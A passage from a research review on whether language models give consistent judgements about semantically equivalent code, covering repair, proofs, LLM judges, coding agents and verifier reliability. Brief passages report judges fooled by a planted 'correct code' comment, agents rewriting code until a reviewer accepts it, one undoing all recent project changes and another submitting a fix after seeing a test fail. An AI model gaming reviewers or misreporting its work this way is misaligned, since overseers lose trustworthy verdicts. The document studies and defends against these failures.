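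The Java results show that chance doesn't fully explain why the models failed to find some faults again. Suppose *q* is a model's chance of finding a given fault. If the programs were unchanged, the expected share of found faults that the model would find again is the mean of *q*² divided by the mean of *q*, which is never less than the mean of *q*. The models found about 25% of the Java faults in the first round, so they should have found at least about 25% of those again. After one application of a change, they found only 15.8%. In Python they found 27% of the faults in the first round and 42.9% of those again, so the Python figure alone doesn't establish that rewriting did any harm. Applying changes eight times instead of once lowered the shares to 8.6% in Java and 29.3% in Python, which is better evidence that the changes matter.

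Two of the four changes add misleading text, so the headline figure doesn't measure the effect of rewriting alone. The models also had to identify a line in programs that were often hundreds of lines long, and the published prompt doesn't mention numbering the lines. A model that recognised the faulty statement but miscounted would get no credit. Of the faults that models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to weaker attention to later code, but miscounting would produce the same pattern. Miscounting can't explain the losses after renaming, though, because renaming doesn't move any lines.

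### Repairing a bug

Rabbi and Yang tested five small models from the PLBART and CodeT5 families that other researchers had fine-tuned to fix bugs. These models are much older than the chatbots in most other studies. Each model made ten attempts at every bug, and a bug counted as fixed if any attempt passed the tests.

The abstract reports drops of over 50% "under several transformations". Excluding the transformation with only seven cases, the results show a drop that large only for renaming a local variable. With that change, the published scores fell from 14.53% to 6.54% for the weakest model and from 24.81% to 12.28% for the strongest.

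These percentages seem to contain an arithmetic error. The renaming test has 100 bugs, so every score should be a whole-number percentage. But all ten scores equal the number of fixed bugs divided by 100 plus that number. For example, 14.53% is 17/117 and 6.54% is 7/107. The test with seven bugs has scores such as 12.5% (1/8) and 22.22% (2/9), which are impossible with a denominator of seven. Dividing the renaming results by 100 gives falls from 17% to 7% and from 33% to 14%. The corrected relative losses are 58% to 63%, a little worse than the published 50.5% to 57.3%.

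This is a striking loss from changing one variable's name to another plausible name. A general dependence on names doesn't explain it, because renaming a parameter by the same method changed the published scores by no more than 6% in either direction. Rabbi and Yang suggest that variable and parameter names may interact differently with what the models learned, but they didn't test this.

Newer models appear to lose less performance when code is rewritten. *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026) describes a study by de Koning and colleagues in which seven models tried to repair Java bugs after the code's names and structure were changed. Their success fell by between 4.1% (GPT-4o) and 16.0% (Llama 3.1). It fell more on bugs whose original code was more familiar to the model, which suggests memorisation.

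### Writing assertions for hardware

Chip designers write assertions, statements about a circuit that a simulator or a formal tool can check. Consider this fragment of a design:

```
if (a) x = y;
else if (b) x = z;
```

An assertion for the second assignment must state that `x` becomes `z` when `a` is false and `b` is true. A model that writes only "when `b` is true" has not accounted for the first branch.

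Aditi had two open models write such assertions for 40 designs containing 295 assignments. Both are small, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and Aditi used ready-made versions with weights compressed to 4 bits, on a computer with 16 GB of memory. A script used truth tables to check that the condition in each assertion was logically equivalent to the correct one. Aditi then rewrote the designs in three ways:

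| Rewrite | Qwen: right answers lost | Qwen: change in accuracy | DeepSeek: right answers lost | DeepSeek: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operands reordered | 19 of 196 (9.7%) | −2.9 points | 24 of 149 (16.1%) | +5.0 points |
| Identifiers renamed | 21 of 206 (10.2%) | −1.0 | 31 of 159 (19.5%) | +9.8 |
| Redundant parentheses added | 45 of 206 (21.8%) | −11.2 | 43 of 159 (27.0%) | −4.1 |

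Adding parentheses reduced accuracy the most in both models, although it changes no names or operators and only makes the grouping more explicit. Qwen's resulting 11-point drop is the only change in accuracy whose 95% interval excludes zero. After renaming, DeepSeek gained 60 correct answers and lost 31, but with only 40 designs, the interval for its net gain runs from −2.5 to +21.6 points, so renaming may not help it on other designs.

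Aditi ran the models at temperature 0, so sampling noise can't explain the losses, though near-ties between token probabilities may explain some of them. The assertions for each design also come from a single response, so one misreading can make several of them wrong.

Aditi read 30 of the lost answers. Two broke the required format by merging several assignments into one assertion. The other 28 had logical errors, such as a missing condition from an earlier branch or "and" in place of "or".

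The harm from such an error depends on whether the assertion is missing a condition or has an extra one. If it omits "`a` is false", it requires `x` to equal `z` even when the first branch runs, so a correct design will trigger a false alarm and an engineer will investigate. If it has an extra condition, it checks too few cases and misses bugs in the others. Nobody has measured how often larger models make either kind of error after rewrites like these.

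### When a proof stops working

Formal proofs are checked independently of the model. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* uses this to examine whether a Lean proof that a program meets its specification still works after a programmer rewrites the program without changing what it does.

The researchers built a benchmark called RefactorProof from the 185 tasks in VERINA, an existing collection of Lean programs with specifications, that compiled on their system. They rewrote each implementation by fixed rules and kept the specification and proof identical to the byte. For every variant, Lean also had to verify a separate theorem that the old and new implementations return the same result on all inputs. The file with this certificate is never available to the proof under test, which therefore can't borrow from it. That left 458 variants in three classes:

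- **Definitional.** The program stores its whole result under a temporary name and then returns it. Lean treats the two versions as the same by definition.
- **Structural.** The body of the function, or just its `else` branch, moves into a helper function.
- **Semantic.** Two operands swap places, as when `a + b` becomes `b + a`, or a condition and its branches are inverted. Showing equality takes a theorem about addition or conditionals.

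People had written reference proofs for 46 of the tasks. The other proofs come from open models trained for theorem proving, with up to 32 billion parameters. These are the average shares of variants on which an unchanged proof still worked:

| Source of the proof | Tasks with a proof | Definitional | Structural | Semantic | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (reference proofs) | 46 | 100% | 4.3% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
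| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 31 | 100% | 13.3% | 72.2% | 59.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 26 | 100% | 26.0% | 67.6% | 64.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 29 | 100% | 26.8% | 72.4% | 64.6% |

Moving code into a helper breaks nearly all the human-written reference proofs. Most of them begin by replacing the function's name with its body. After the rewrite, the body is only a call to the helper, so the next step of the proof no longer applies. Adding the helper's name to one existing step repaired 109 of the 139 failures that the researchers tried to fix this way.

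Some proofs instead state that the function equals its original body by definition. These proofs still worked after structural changes in all six tasks where they occurred, because Lean can unfold the helper. They failed in all three tasks with semantic changes, where the body really is different.

On the 21 to 25 tasks for which both a person and a given model had a proof, the model's proof survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often than the person's. This comparison covers only short, easy programs. Even with five attempts, each of the three provers proved only 14% to 16% of VERINA's 189 tasks. Survival also depends on which proof a model happens to produce, since on more than half of the tasks for which a model had several valid proofs, those proofs didn't all survive the same variants.

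These figures measure how fragile a finished proof is, not whether the model is consistent, because the model isn't queried again after the program is rewritten. Failures are also easier to notice in proofs, since Lean rejects a proof that no longer fits the program and the programmer loses some time repairing it, while no error message appears when a model's prediction about a program changes from right to wrong.

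### Judging whether a program is correct

Companies and researchers use language models as judges, for example to grade code that has no tests. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave a judge a contest problem and one program, and asked whether the program solved the problem. They used 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five programming languages, all written by people. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, which wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

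Replacing every variable name with 24 random letters generally made the judges more lenient. So did a comment at the top reading "correct code". The table has the share of incorrect Python programs that four of the judges accepted:

| Judge | Original program | Random names | "Correct code" comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 44.6% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
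| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 18.1% | 41.9% |

The judges also accepted more of the correct programs, which makes the problem hard to see in an overall score. With random names, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on Python fell only from 72.5% to 71.0%, but the share of incorrect programs it accepted rose by more than half. That increase would matter much more to someone using a judge to catch bad code.

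Moon and colleagues suspect that the judges treat long names as a sign of sophistication. When they varied the name length for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names made it stricter, and names of two letters or more made it increasingly lenient. Adding many unused functions had a similar effect. One had no consistent effect, but with eight the same judge accepted 53% of the incorrect programs. Longer names and unused functions both lengthen the program, and the study can't fully separate the two influences.

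Other text made models more likely to reject correct programs. A comment that misdescribed the program's task cut the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%, the largest fall for that model. The comment gave some reason to suspect that the program solved the wrong problem, although the code was correct.

Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the effect of the misdescriptions but hardly changed the effect of random names, which still raised its acceptance of incorrect programs by 7 points. Writing tests also lowered the judge's accuracy on the original programs from 72% to 67%. The judge didn't run the tests, so it still had to predict what the program would do.

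Models that classify code as safe or vulnerable have a similar weakness. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI tools for code, tested vulnerability detection on 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions in C and C++. Both language models and a smaller specialised classifier were sensitive to changes that exploit superficial features, and a good score on the original code didn't guarantee robustness. But only two of the six kinds of change applied to both vulnerable and safe functions. For the other four, a lower score could mean that the change confused a model or just made it favour one of the two answers.

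### Comparing patches without running them

Judging a program is easier with a trusted solution to compare it with. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) asked a model whether two patches for the same bug would pass and fail the same tests in a project's test suite. The model could search the project's files and read the tests but couldn't run the project's code.

In one of their examples, a familiar function name misled the model. Two patches for Django, a Python web framework, are meant to print a year as two digits. The first calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters. With ordinary prompting, the model judged the patches equivalent because it assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function. But in that file, `format` is a function defined by Django that expects a date, so the first patch crashes.

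Ugare and Chandra's remedy is a template that requires the model to state what each patch changes, trace every relevant test under both patches, and give a counterexample if it concludes that the patches differ. On 170 pairs of patches chosen to be difficult, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, from 78.2% to 88.8%, but it also raised the average number of steps from 10 to 28.

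Accuracy rose more for equivalent pairs (from 78.0% to 93.0%) than for pairs that differ (from 78.6% to 82.9%). These percentages are consistent with 100 equivalent pairs and 70 different ones. If so, the model still made 19 errors with the template: it called 12 pairs of patches equivalent although their test results differed, and called 7 equivalent pairs different.

In a second experiment, closer to everyday use, the researchers took 200 patches written by a Gemini 3 Pro agent, half of them correct, and asked Opus 4.5 whether each was equivalent to the official fix. It was right 93.0% of the time with the template and 87.0% without it. A program that only measured the textual similarity between each patch and the official fix scored 73%, even with its threshold tuned on the same patches. The remaining errors have familiar causes. The model assumed what a function did without tracing it,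 guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from their names, or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it.

These are accuracy figures. Ugare and Chandra didn't rewrite the patches, so we don't know how often renaming a patch's variables would change the model's verdict. Testing this would need no new labels, because renaming variables doesn't change which tests a patch passes.

### Coding agents that can run the code

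A coding agent is a model that reads files, edits them, runs commands and reacts to the results in a loop, so it can discover that its first impression was wrong. Mahmud and colleagues tested whether agents still fix real bugs after the surrounding project is rewritten. They used 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of issues from software projects. They ran each of four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) in two agent programs, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode.

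Every agent attempted each original task 20 times and each of its 20 rewritten versions once, for 17,280 runs in all. Comparing the average success rates on the originals and the rewrites keeps run-to-run noise from being mistaken for an effect of rewriting.

Rewriting lowered the success rate in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. The average fall was about 2 points, and the largest was 6.7, for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in six combinations, where chance alone would produce about one. The researchers had chosen tasks that Opus 4.5 could solve, and they acknowledge that this may have raised its scores on the originals. If so, it would also exaggerate that model's falls.

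No model was consistently the most robust. Qwen lost the least of the four models with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified (0.2 points), but the most with OpenCode on the same tasks (5.2 points).

The design allows a statistical guarantee that most robustness studies can't offer. A small program defines the probability of every possible rewritten version, and the researchers draw versions from it independently. Standard inequalities then limit how far the observed success rate can be from the true average over all versions. According to Hoeffding's inequality, for example, the success rate in *n* independent runs is within

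√(ln 40 / 2*n*)

of the true rate with a probability of at least 95%.

For 20 runs, that gives a margin of 30 points. For the difference between original and rewritten versions over a whole benchmark, the same inequality gives a margin of about 8 points. This is more than the largest fall, so Mahmud and colleagues report narrower, approximate intervals from bootstrap resampling. Both kinds of interval cover only these 54 tasks and this way of choosing rewrites, and both depend on the rewrites preserving behaviour.

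The data can't reliably identify which tasks are fragile, so the researchers' conclusion that the harm is concentrated in a few tasks is less certain. They attribute about two thirds of the 6.7-point fall to three tasks. But when they compared 432 pairs of task and agent individually, only 14 had an interval that excluded zero, and about 22 would do so by chance if the intervals were exact.

Rewriting also raised the cost of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified in all eight combinations, by up to 23%. In one case, unused strings in the rewritten project matched a keyword from the bug report and distracted an agent that was searching for it. Another agent checked the project's history, found the latest changes and undid them all. A third made a faulty fix, saw a test fail, wrongly blamed a string that the rewrite had split in two, and submitted the fix anyway.

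Drăgoi found no loss in a smaller study at Delft University of Technology. Drăgoi ran Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex, with GPT-5.1-codex, ten times on each version of 25 tasks from two Java projects. A tool renamed about 900 identifiers per task on average, and additional versions also had restructured control flow and reordered methods. A model suggested sensible alternative names, so the renaming removed familiar words without hiding the code's purpose.

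Claude Code's average score rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points on the rewritten versions, and Codex's changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 points. None of these differences was significant in a paired test. Drăgoi also tested for equivalence, which most studies skip. The data ruled out a change of more than 2.5 points for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. The rest were inconclusive because repeated runs varied so much. On one rewritten task, ten Codex runs with identical scores used between 1.7 million and 19.1 million tokens.

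The scoring may make the agents look more consistent than they are. Drăgoi's score is the share of tests that pass, and most tasks have between 100 and 400 tests, many of which the project passed before the agent did anything. Failing five tests in a suite of 200 lowers the score by 2.5 points, so an agent could fail to fix the bug in the rewritten project and still score within the margin. Mahmud and colleagues count a run as a success only if every required test passes, which could be one reason they found a loss.

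Drăgoi contrasts the agents' stability with the 70-point drops that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report for output prediction. Those drops probably come from counting programs that could not be unrolled, so the real contrast is smaller. The losses of 4% to 16% in program repair are a better comparison, although the models tested there are also older than the agents' models.

Agents do much worse when they have to find a security flaw. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), their average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original projects to 19.1% after rewrites modelled on ordinary development work. Six artificial rewrites common in earlier studies lowered it only to 26.9%. The agents included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell from 16.7% to zero under one kind of rewrite. Some rewrites that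 had little effect individually had a larger effect when combined.

One possible reason for the difference is feedback. An agent fixing a reported bug has a description of the problem and a test suite that can expose a bad patch. An agent looking for an unknown vulnerability may not see anything fail until it has found the flaw, so if unfamiliar code misleads it about where to look, running the program won't necessarily reveal the mistake.

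## How far to trust an inconsistent model as a verifier

Model-based verification uses a model's judgement to decide whether code is correct, without running the code or using a proof checker. When a model gives contradictory answers about equivalent programs, at least one answer is wrong, so we can calculate a minimum error rate without knowing the right answers. Agreement doesn't limit the error rate, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong every time.

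### What disagreement proves

If a model predicts 6 for one program and 10 for an equivalent one, at least one prediction is wrong. Let *d* be the share of pairs on which the two predictions differ. Each of those pairs contains at least one error in two predictions, so the average error rate over originals and variants is at least

*d* / 2.

If *d* is 10%, the model's predictions differ on ten of every 100 pairs, and each of those pairs contains at least one error. At least ten of the 200 predictions are therefore wrong, an error rate of at least 5%. The model could still get every original right and 10% of the variants wrong. If the 100 programs are a random sample, the margin of error on *d* is about 6 points, so the minimum error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

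The true error rate is usually higher. If *b* is the share of pairs with two different wrong answers and *c* the share with the same wrong answer twice, the average error rate is exactly

*d*/2 + *b*/2 + *c*.

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the model's answers differed on 26 pairs, including six where both answers were wrong, and it gave the same wrong answer to both versions in another four. Its error rate is therefore 13 + 3 + 4 = 20%, while disagreement alone shows only that the rate is at least 13%. For yes-or-no verdicts, *b* is zero because two different answers can't both be wrong, so the minimum misses only the errors the model makes on both versions.

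We need the repeat-ask baseline to attribute a changed answer to a rewrite. This calculation doesn't need it, because a wrong answer caused by sampling noise is still wrong. The calculation does assume that both programs have the same correct answer. That assumption can fail if a program must finish within a time limit to count as correct, because one program may meet the limit while a slower equivalent doesn't.

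Testing several versions of each program gives a tighter lower bound on the error rate. Suppose a model sees ten versions of `f` and answers 6 for seven of them, 10 for two and 4 for one. Whatever the true output is, at most seven answers are right, so at least 30% are wrong. In general, the error rate is at least one minus the average share of the most common answer. Comparing the same ten answers in pairs gives a lower bound of only 26%, half the share of pairs that differ (23 of 45, or 51%).

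In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) proved the *d*/2 bound for a related task in which models write programs. They had 16 models write ten programs for each exercise in HumanEval and in MBPP, another set of basic Python exercises, and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between the programs revealed about two thirds of the exercises on which a model had made any error. Ranking the models by disagreement also gave nearly the same order as ranking them against the right answers, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

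The bound was a poor estimate of the error rate itself. On MBPP, the programs disagreed 12% of the time, so the error rate had to be at least 6%, but it was actually 30%. On HumanEval, the bound was about 3% and the actual rate was 10.5%. Disagreement also exposed fewer of the errors at low temperature. It exposed 54% of the MBPP exercises that GPT-4o got wrong at a temperature of 0.2, compared with 81% at a temperature of 1, although some of the extra disagreement may come from mistakes that the higher temperature caused.

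### Checking models when nobody knows the answer

For a short Python function, consistency checks are an indirect way to find errors that running the code would expose at once. They are more useful when the right answer is unavailable. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes them for models that outperform the people checking them.

Their clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who should win. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. A novice can tell that at least one score in each of these cases must be wrong, but not which. Giving Leela eight times as much search cut the number of failures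 by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to forecast events. For 12.5% of questions, its probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points across paraphrases. As a control, they asked the identical question four times and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the large discrepancies.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested whether more consistent models are also more accurate, using forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Across forecasters, inconsistency and error rose together, but the strength of the correlation depended on the check. For paraphrases, the check most like comparing equivalent programs, it was about 0.6 on questions from forecasting websites and only 0.1 to 0.2 on questions written from news articles. For checks on conditional probabilities, it was 0.7 to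 0.9. These checks require several different numbers to fit together, which is harder to achieve by accident than giving one number twice. Some of the correlation arises because stronger models do better on both measures.

Paleka and colleagues then adjusted a model's forecasts to make them agree with each other. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster can pass the paraphrase check perfectly by answering 50% to every question, just as a model can give equivalent programs the same prediction by predicting 0 as the output of every program.

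### What agreement doesn't prove

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) describes the asymmetry using two experts who take a test. If they disagree on any answer, they can't both have a perfect score. If they agree on every answer, they could both have any given score, including zero.

A verifier that calls every program correct is perfectly consistent. If 95% of the programs it sees are correct, it is also 95% accurate, yet it accepts every faulty one. Mistral 7B came close to this when it accepted nearly every pair of programs as equivalent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a verifier accepts wrong work, because overall accuracy can hide a high rate of these errors.

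Other verifiers make the opposite mistake and reject correct code. In *RTLReviewBench* (Yasir Mahmud, 2026), 12 models reviewed 114 matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware modules, and wrongly rejected more than five correct modules for every bug they missed. Individual models rejected 2% to 59% of the correct modules, according to *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. A reviewer that rejects everything is as consistent as one that accepts everything, so a consistency score can't distinguish an over-strict verifier from a lax one.

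Less extreme models also repeat some errors on every rewrite. If a model misunderstands what a Python operation does, it will probably make the same mistake whatever the variables are called. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how common such errors are in finance questions. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each question and three altered versions of it, using up to ten kinds of alteration, such as paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

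Consistency was more useful than it seems from the 60% figure. About 90% of all answers, right or wrong, scored at least 0.8, so most errors were likely to fall in that group. The published counts give an error rate of 5.8% among the consistent answers and 34% among the others, so a user would be right to distrust the inconsistent ones. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the overall error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but about one in 17 of the accepted answers would still have been wrong.

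*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but repeat the same error across samples about as often or more often. If that holds for code, disagreement between a model's answers may expose a smaller share of its mistakes as models improve.

Agreement between different models is better evidence than one model's agreement with itself, but the models share errors too. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 items in the finance study, when independent errors would have produced about 45. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. For *k* judges with correlation *r*, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

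*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *k* = 10 and *r* = 0.21, this is about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/*r*, or about 4.8.

### Average and worst-case reliability

So far, the versions of a program have been a fair sample. The calculation changes if somebody chooses which version the verifier sees. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a faulty program 2% of the time, with an independent chance of error on each equivalent version. The probability that it accepts at least one of 20 versions is

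1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> = 33%.

With 100 versions it is 87%. This can happen without anyone intending harm. If a coding agent keeps rewriting its program until a reviewer accepts it, the agent is selecting among versions, even if no rewrite fixes the fault.

Selection can make an acceptance much weaker evidence that a program is correct. Suppose half of all submitted programs are faulty and the verifier accepts every correct one. If each program gets one chance, about 2% of the accepted programs are faulty. If each faulty program gets 20 chances, 25% are.

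The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. The verifier might instead always accept the same 2% of faulty programs, however they are written, and always reject the others. Then the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 versions of a faulty program stays at 2%. At the other extreme, if it never accepts more than one version of the same faulty program, that chance rises to 40% (20 × 2%), and 29% of the accepted programs are faulty. The average error rate is the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires testing the verifier on many versions of the same programs.

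A verifier's errors probably cluster on the same programs, as prediction errors did when Spiess and colleagues changed the programs' inputs. But the degree of clustering may differ, because a verifier would give verdicts on rewritten programs, while their study tested predictions on new inputs.

Testing on random rewrites can also underestimate the failures that a deliberate search would find. Fluri and colleagues replaced random chess positions with a search that favoured positions where Leela's scores disagreed most. At the highest search setting they used for this comparison, very large discrepancies (above 0.75) became up to nine times as common, even though small ones became rarer. A low failure rate on random rewrites therefore estimates average reliability, and the worst case may be much worse.

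### Does inconsistency show a lack of understanding?

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska argue that models don't have stable reasoning about what code means if their predictions change when the code is rewritten without changing its behavior. They attribute the problem to the "absence of formal semantic constraints" and think larger models and more training code won't solve it. They propose combining language models with formal methods.

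Their own data only partly support this position. The 70-point drops they cite for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 probably come from counting programs that nobody could unroll. Their expert readers also found flawed reasoning in only 0.2% of each model's correct predictions on the original programs, or about one answer per model. Qwen3-Coder got only half of the programs right, but the experts judged the reasoning sound in 97% of its correct predictions.

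Those judgements aren't conclusive either. GPT-5.2 sometimes gives its answer before explaining it, and even a sound explanation written afterwards doesn't show how the model reached the answer. The programs may also have been in its training data.

Evidence from inside models counts against the strongest version of the claim, that they contain no semantic information at all. Besides their own results on variable roles, Vasson and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered intermediate execution states from models trained on a small artificial language. They also cite a study in which models trained to fill in hidden parts of code could still do so after renaming and reordering. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so such results don't establish that the model's predictions depend on it.

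Another view is that models are inconsistent because they reason too little before answering, or because particular models are weak. A model that has to answer immediately would rely more on names and familiar patterns than one that can work through the program. The results for pure rewrites fit this view well. DeepSeek-R1 lost far less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, and renaming barely affected Gemini 3 Pro.

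Low reasoning effort doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. Incorrect hints hurt o3-mini more at high effort than at low effort, Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy from rewrites alone even with its thinking mode on, and agents found fewer vulnerabilities after ordinary rewrites.

Inconsistency may return on longer programs, even for models that reason. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) used 400 cases and found that settings with reasoning did much better than those without it. But the best setting scored 93% with shorter inputs and 77% with longer ones, and below 66% on both tasks that asked about a program's state partway through. These accuracy figures don't measure consistency directly, but they suggest that near-perfect results on ten-line functions won't carry over to long runs.

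People are sensitive to names too. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite a 2019 paper by Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt whose title gives its main finding, that shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend. Slowing down after a renaming doesn't show that a programmer fails to understand code. The comparison with models isn't exact, because the effect is measured in time for people and usually in wrong answers for models. But a programmer can get the answer right by taking longer, which a model answering directly can't do. If people had to answer within a few seconds, renaming might make them inconsistent too. The human result therefore fits the effort explanation better than the idea that any sensitivity to names proves a lack of understanding.

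On current evidence, limited effort explains most of the inconsistency on short programs with pure rewrites, but much less of it when the text is misleading or the task is larger. A direct test would run one model at several effort levels on programs and their renamed versions, which take no more steps than the originals, and ask about each version repeatedly. If disagreement between versions fell, as effort rose, to the rate at which the model's answers differ on the same version, limited effort would explain the inconsistency. If it levelled off above that rate, the model would have a weakness that more effort doesn't remove.

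Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's recommendation holds even if they are wrong on this point. A model that understands programs well can still make mistakes, and no measured rate of consistency guarantees that a particular verdict is right.

### Deciding whether to rely on a verdict

The order below puts the strongest evidence first.

1. **Run the code if you can.** For a question about one input, running the program settles the matter. For a question about correctness in general, tests cover only the inputs they include, so a model can help most by suggesting inputs that might expose a fault.

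2. **Use a proof checker if there is a formal specification.** An accepted proof covers every input in the theorem, however inconsistent the model that wrote it is. Check that the proof has no gaps. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, the researchers had Lean list the assumptions behind all 458 equivalence certificates and 423 surviving proofs, and none relied on an unproved placeholder. A person should also review the specification, because a wrong or incomplete one accepts many wrong programs, as *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) points out. Failing to find a proof isn't evidence of a bug. The automatic search in the refactoring study certified only 50 of 122 operand swaps, mainly because it couldn't construct the inductions that recursive programs often need.

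3. **Otherwise, test the verifier on variants of the code in question.** Benchmark results for short functions are a poor substitute. Ask about each version in a separate conversation, and include some versions with real faults. Past bugs from the same project are better than artificial ones, since the models in *RTLReviewBench* missed far fewer injected bugs than real ones on the same designs.

4. **Report the disagreement rate with the number of comparisons.** Finding no disagreement in a small test means little. By a formula that Valentin and colleagues use, 29 independent pairs without a disagreement are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most 10%. Ten such pairs rule out only rates above 26%. Report separately how often the verifier accepted faulty code and rejected correct code.

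5. **Abstain when disagreement is high.** Abstaining means treating the code as unverified and sending it to a person or to a stronger check. If the verifier accepts 17 of 20 equivalent versions and rejects three, at least 15% of its verdicts on that program are wrong, and possibly 85%. Keep the rejections on record, so that nobody can clear a program by submitting another version of it.

The acceptable rate of disagreement depends on the costs. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $1,000 on average, and a reliable human review costs $50. Paying for the review makes sense when the verdict has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. A disagreement rate above 10% is enough to show, without any labelled examples, that the average chance of error exceeds 5%.

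A rate below 10% doesn't show that the verdicts meet the standard, because it doesn't count errors that the model repeats on every version. To estimate those, you need a sample of similar programs whose correctness is independently known. If more than 5% of the consistent verdicts in that sample are wrong, consistent verdicts need review too, though reviewing only some of them may be enough. *JuryProbe* (2026), which concerns factual claims instead of code, describes a system that sends high-risk "accept" decisions for checking against outside evidence, even when a panel of judges agrees. For code, that evidence could come from tests that are impractical to run on every program.

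## Ways to make predictions more consistent

If a script turns two equivalent programs into the same text before a model reads them, the model can't treat them differently. This takes almost no compute, so it's a natural first remedy. Asking the model about several versions of a program and taking a vote needs a few more calls, longer reasoning needs more tokens, and retraining the model needs the most compute.

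Each remedy may work only for the rewrites its designers thought of. It may also make predictions more consistent by making the model less responsive to changes that do alter the program's output.

### Putting every program into a standard form

Researchers call this normalising. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether models can tell which model wrote a piece of code, describes a normaliser for Python. It removes comments, documentation strings and type annotations, renames local variables, parameters and nested functions to `v0`, `v1` and so on, and prints the program back from its parsed form. The function that adds up even numbers becomes:

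```python
def f(v0):
    v1 = 0
    for v2 in v0:
        if v2 % 2 == 0:
            v1 += v2
    return v1
```

The copy with `total` renamed `xkqvtz` becomes identical to the original. Any remaining disagreement between the two predictions is the ordinary variation from asking the model the same question more than once, and storing the first answer for reuse would remove that too.

Stripping comments also removes misleading ones. Telling models to ignore false comments hardly improved their direct answers in tests by Lam and colleagues, but a script that deletes the comments would restore the original prompt and therefore the original score. This suits output prediction, but not judging whether a program is correct, because a comment may be the only statement of what the program is for. The script would also leave misleading print statements in place, because they are part of what the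 program does.

A normaliser is a set of transformations meant to preserve a program's semantics, and these can contain mistakes. The first normaliser in *Style, Not Self* missed the parameters of lambda functions and the names of nested functions, and a later one broke imports inside function bodies. Deleting dead code is even riskier, because removing `if False: yield` can turn a generator function into an ordinary one.

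The theory behind this remedy comes from *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020). Two programs belong to the same group if a chain of permitted transformations, each applied in either direction, connects them. If the normaliser converts every program in a group to the same member of that group, then any model that receives the normalised program gives the same answer for the whole group, however weak the model is.

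To find that member in practice, they count features such as `for` loops and `printf` statements, and apply only the transformations that lower the total. For example, they change a `for` loop into a `while` loop but never the reverse. Because every transformation lowers the total, the process has to stop. It doesn't always stop at the same program, so their implementation is slightly weaker than the theory.

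They tested it on C++ contest solutions by 204 programmers. A small neural network had to name the author of each program, while an attacker searched for rewrites that would make it name the wrong one. They also trained a copy of the network on attacked programs, for comparison:

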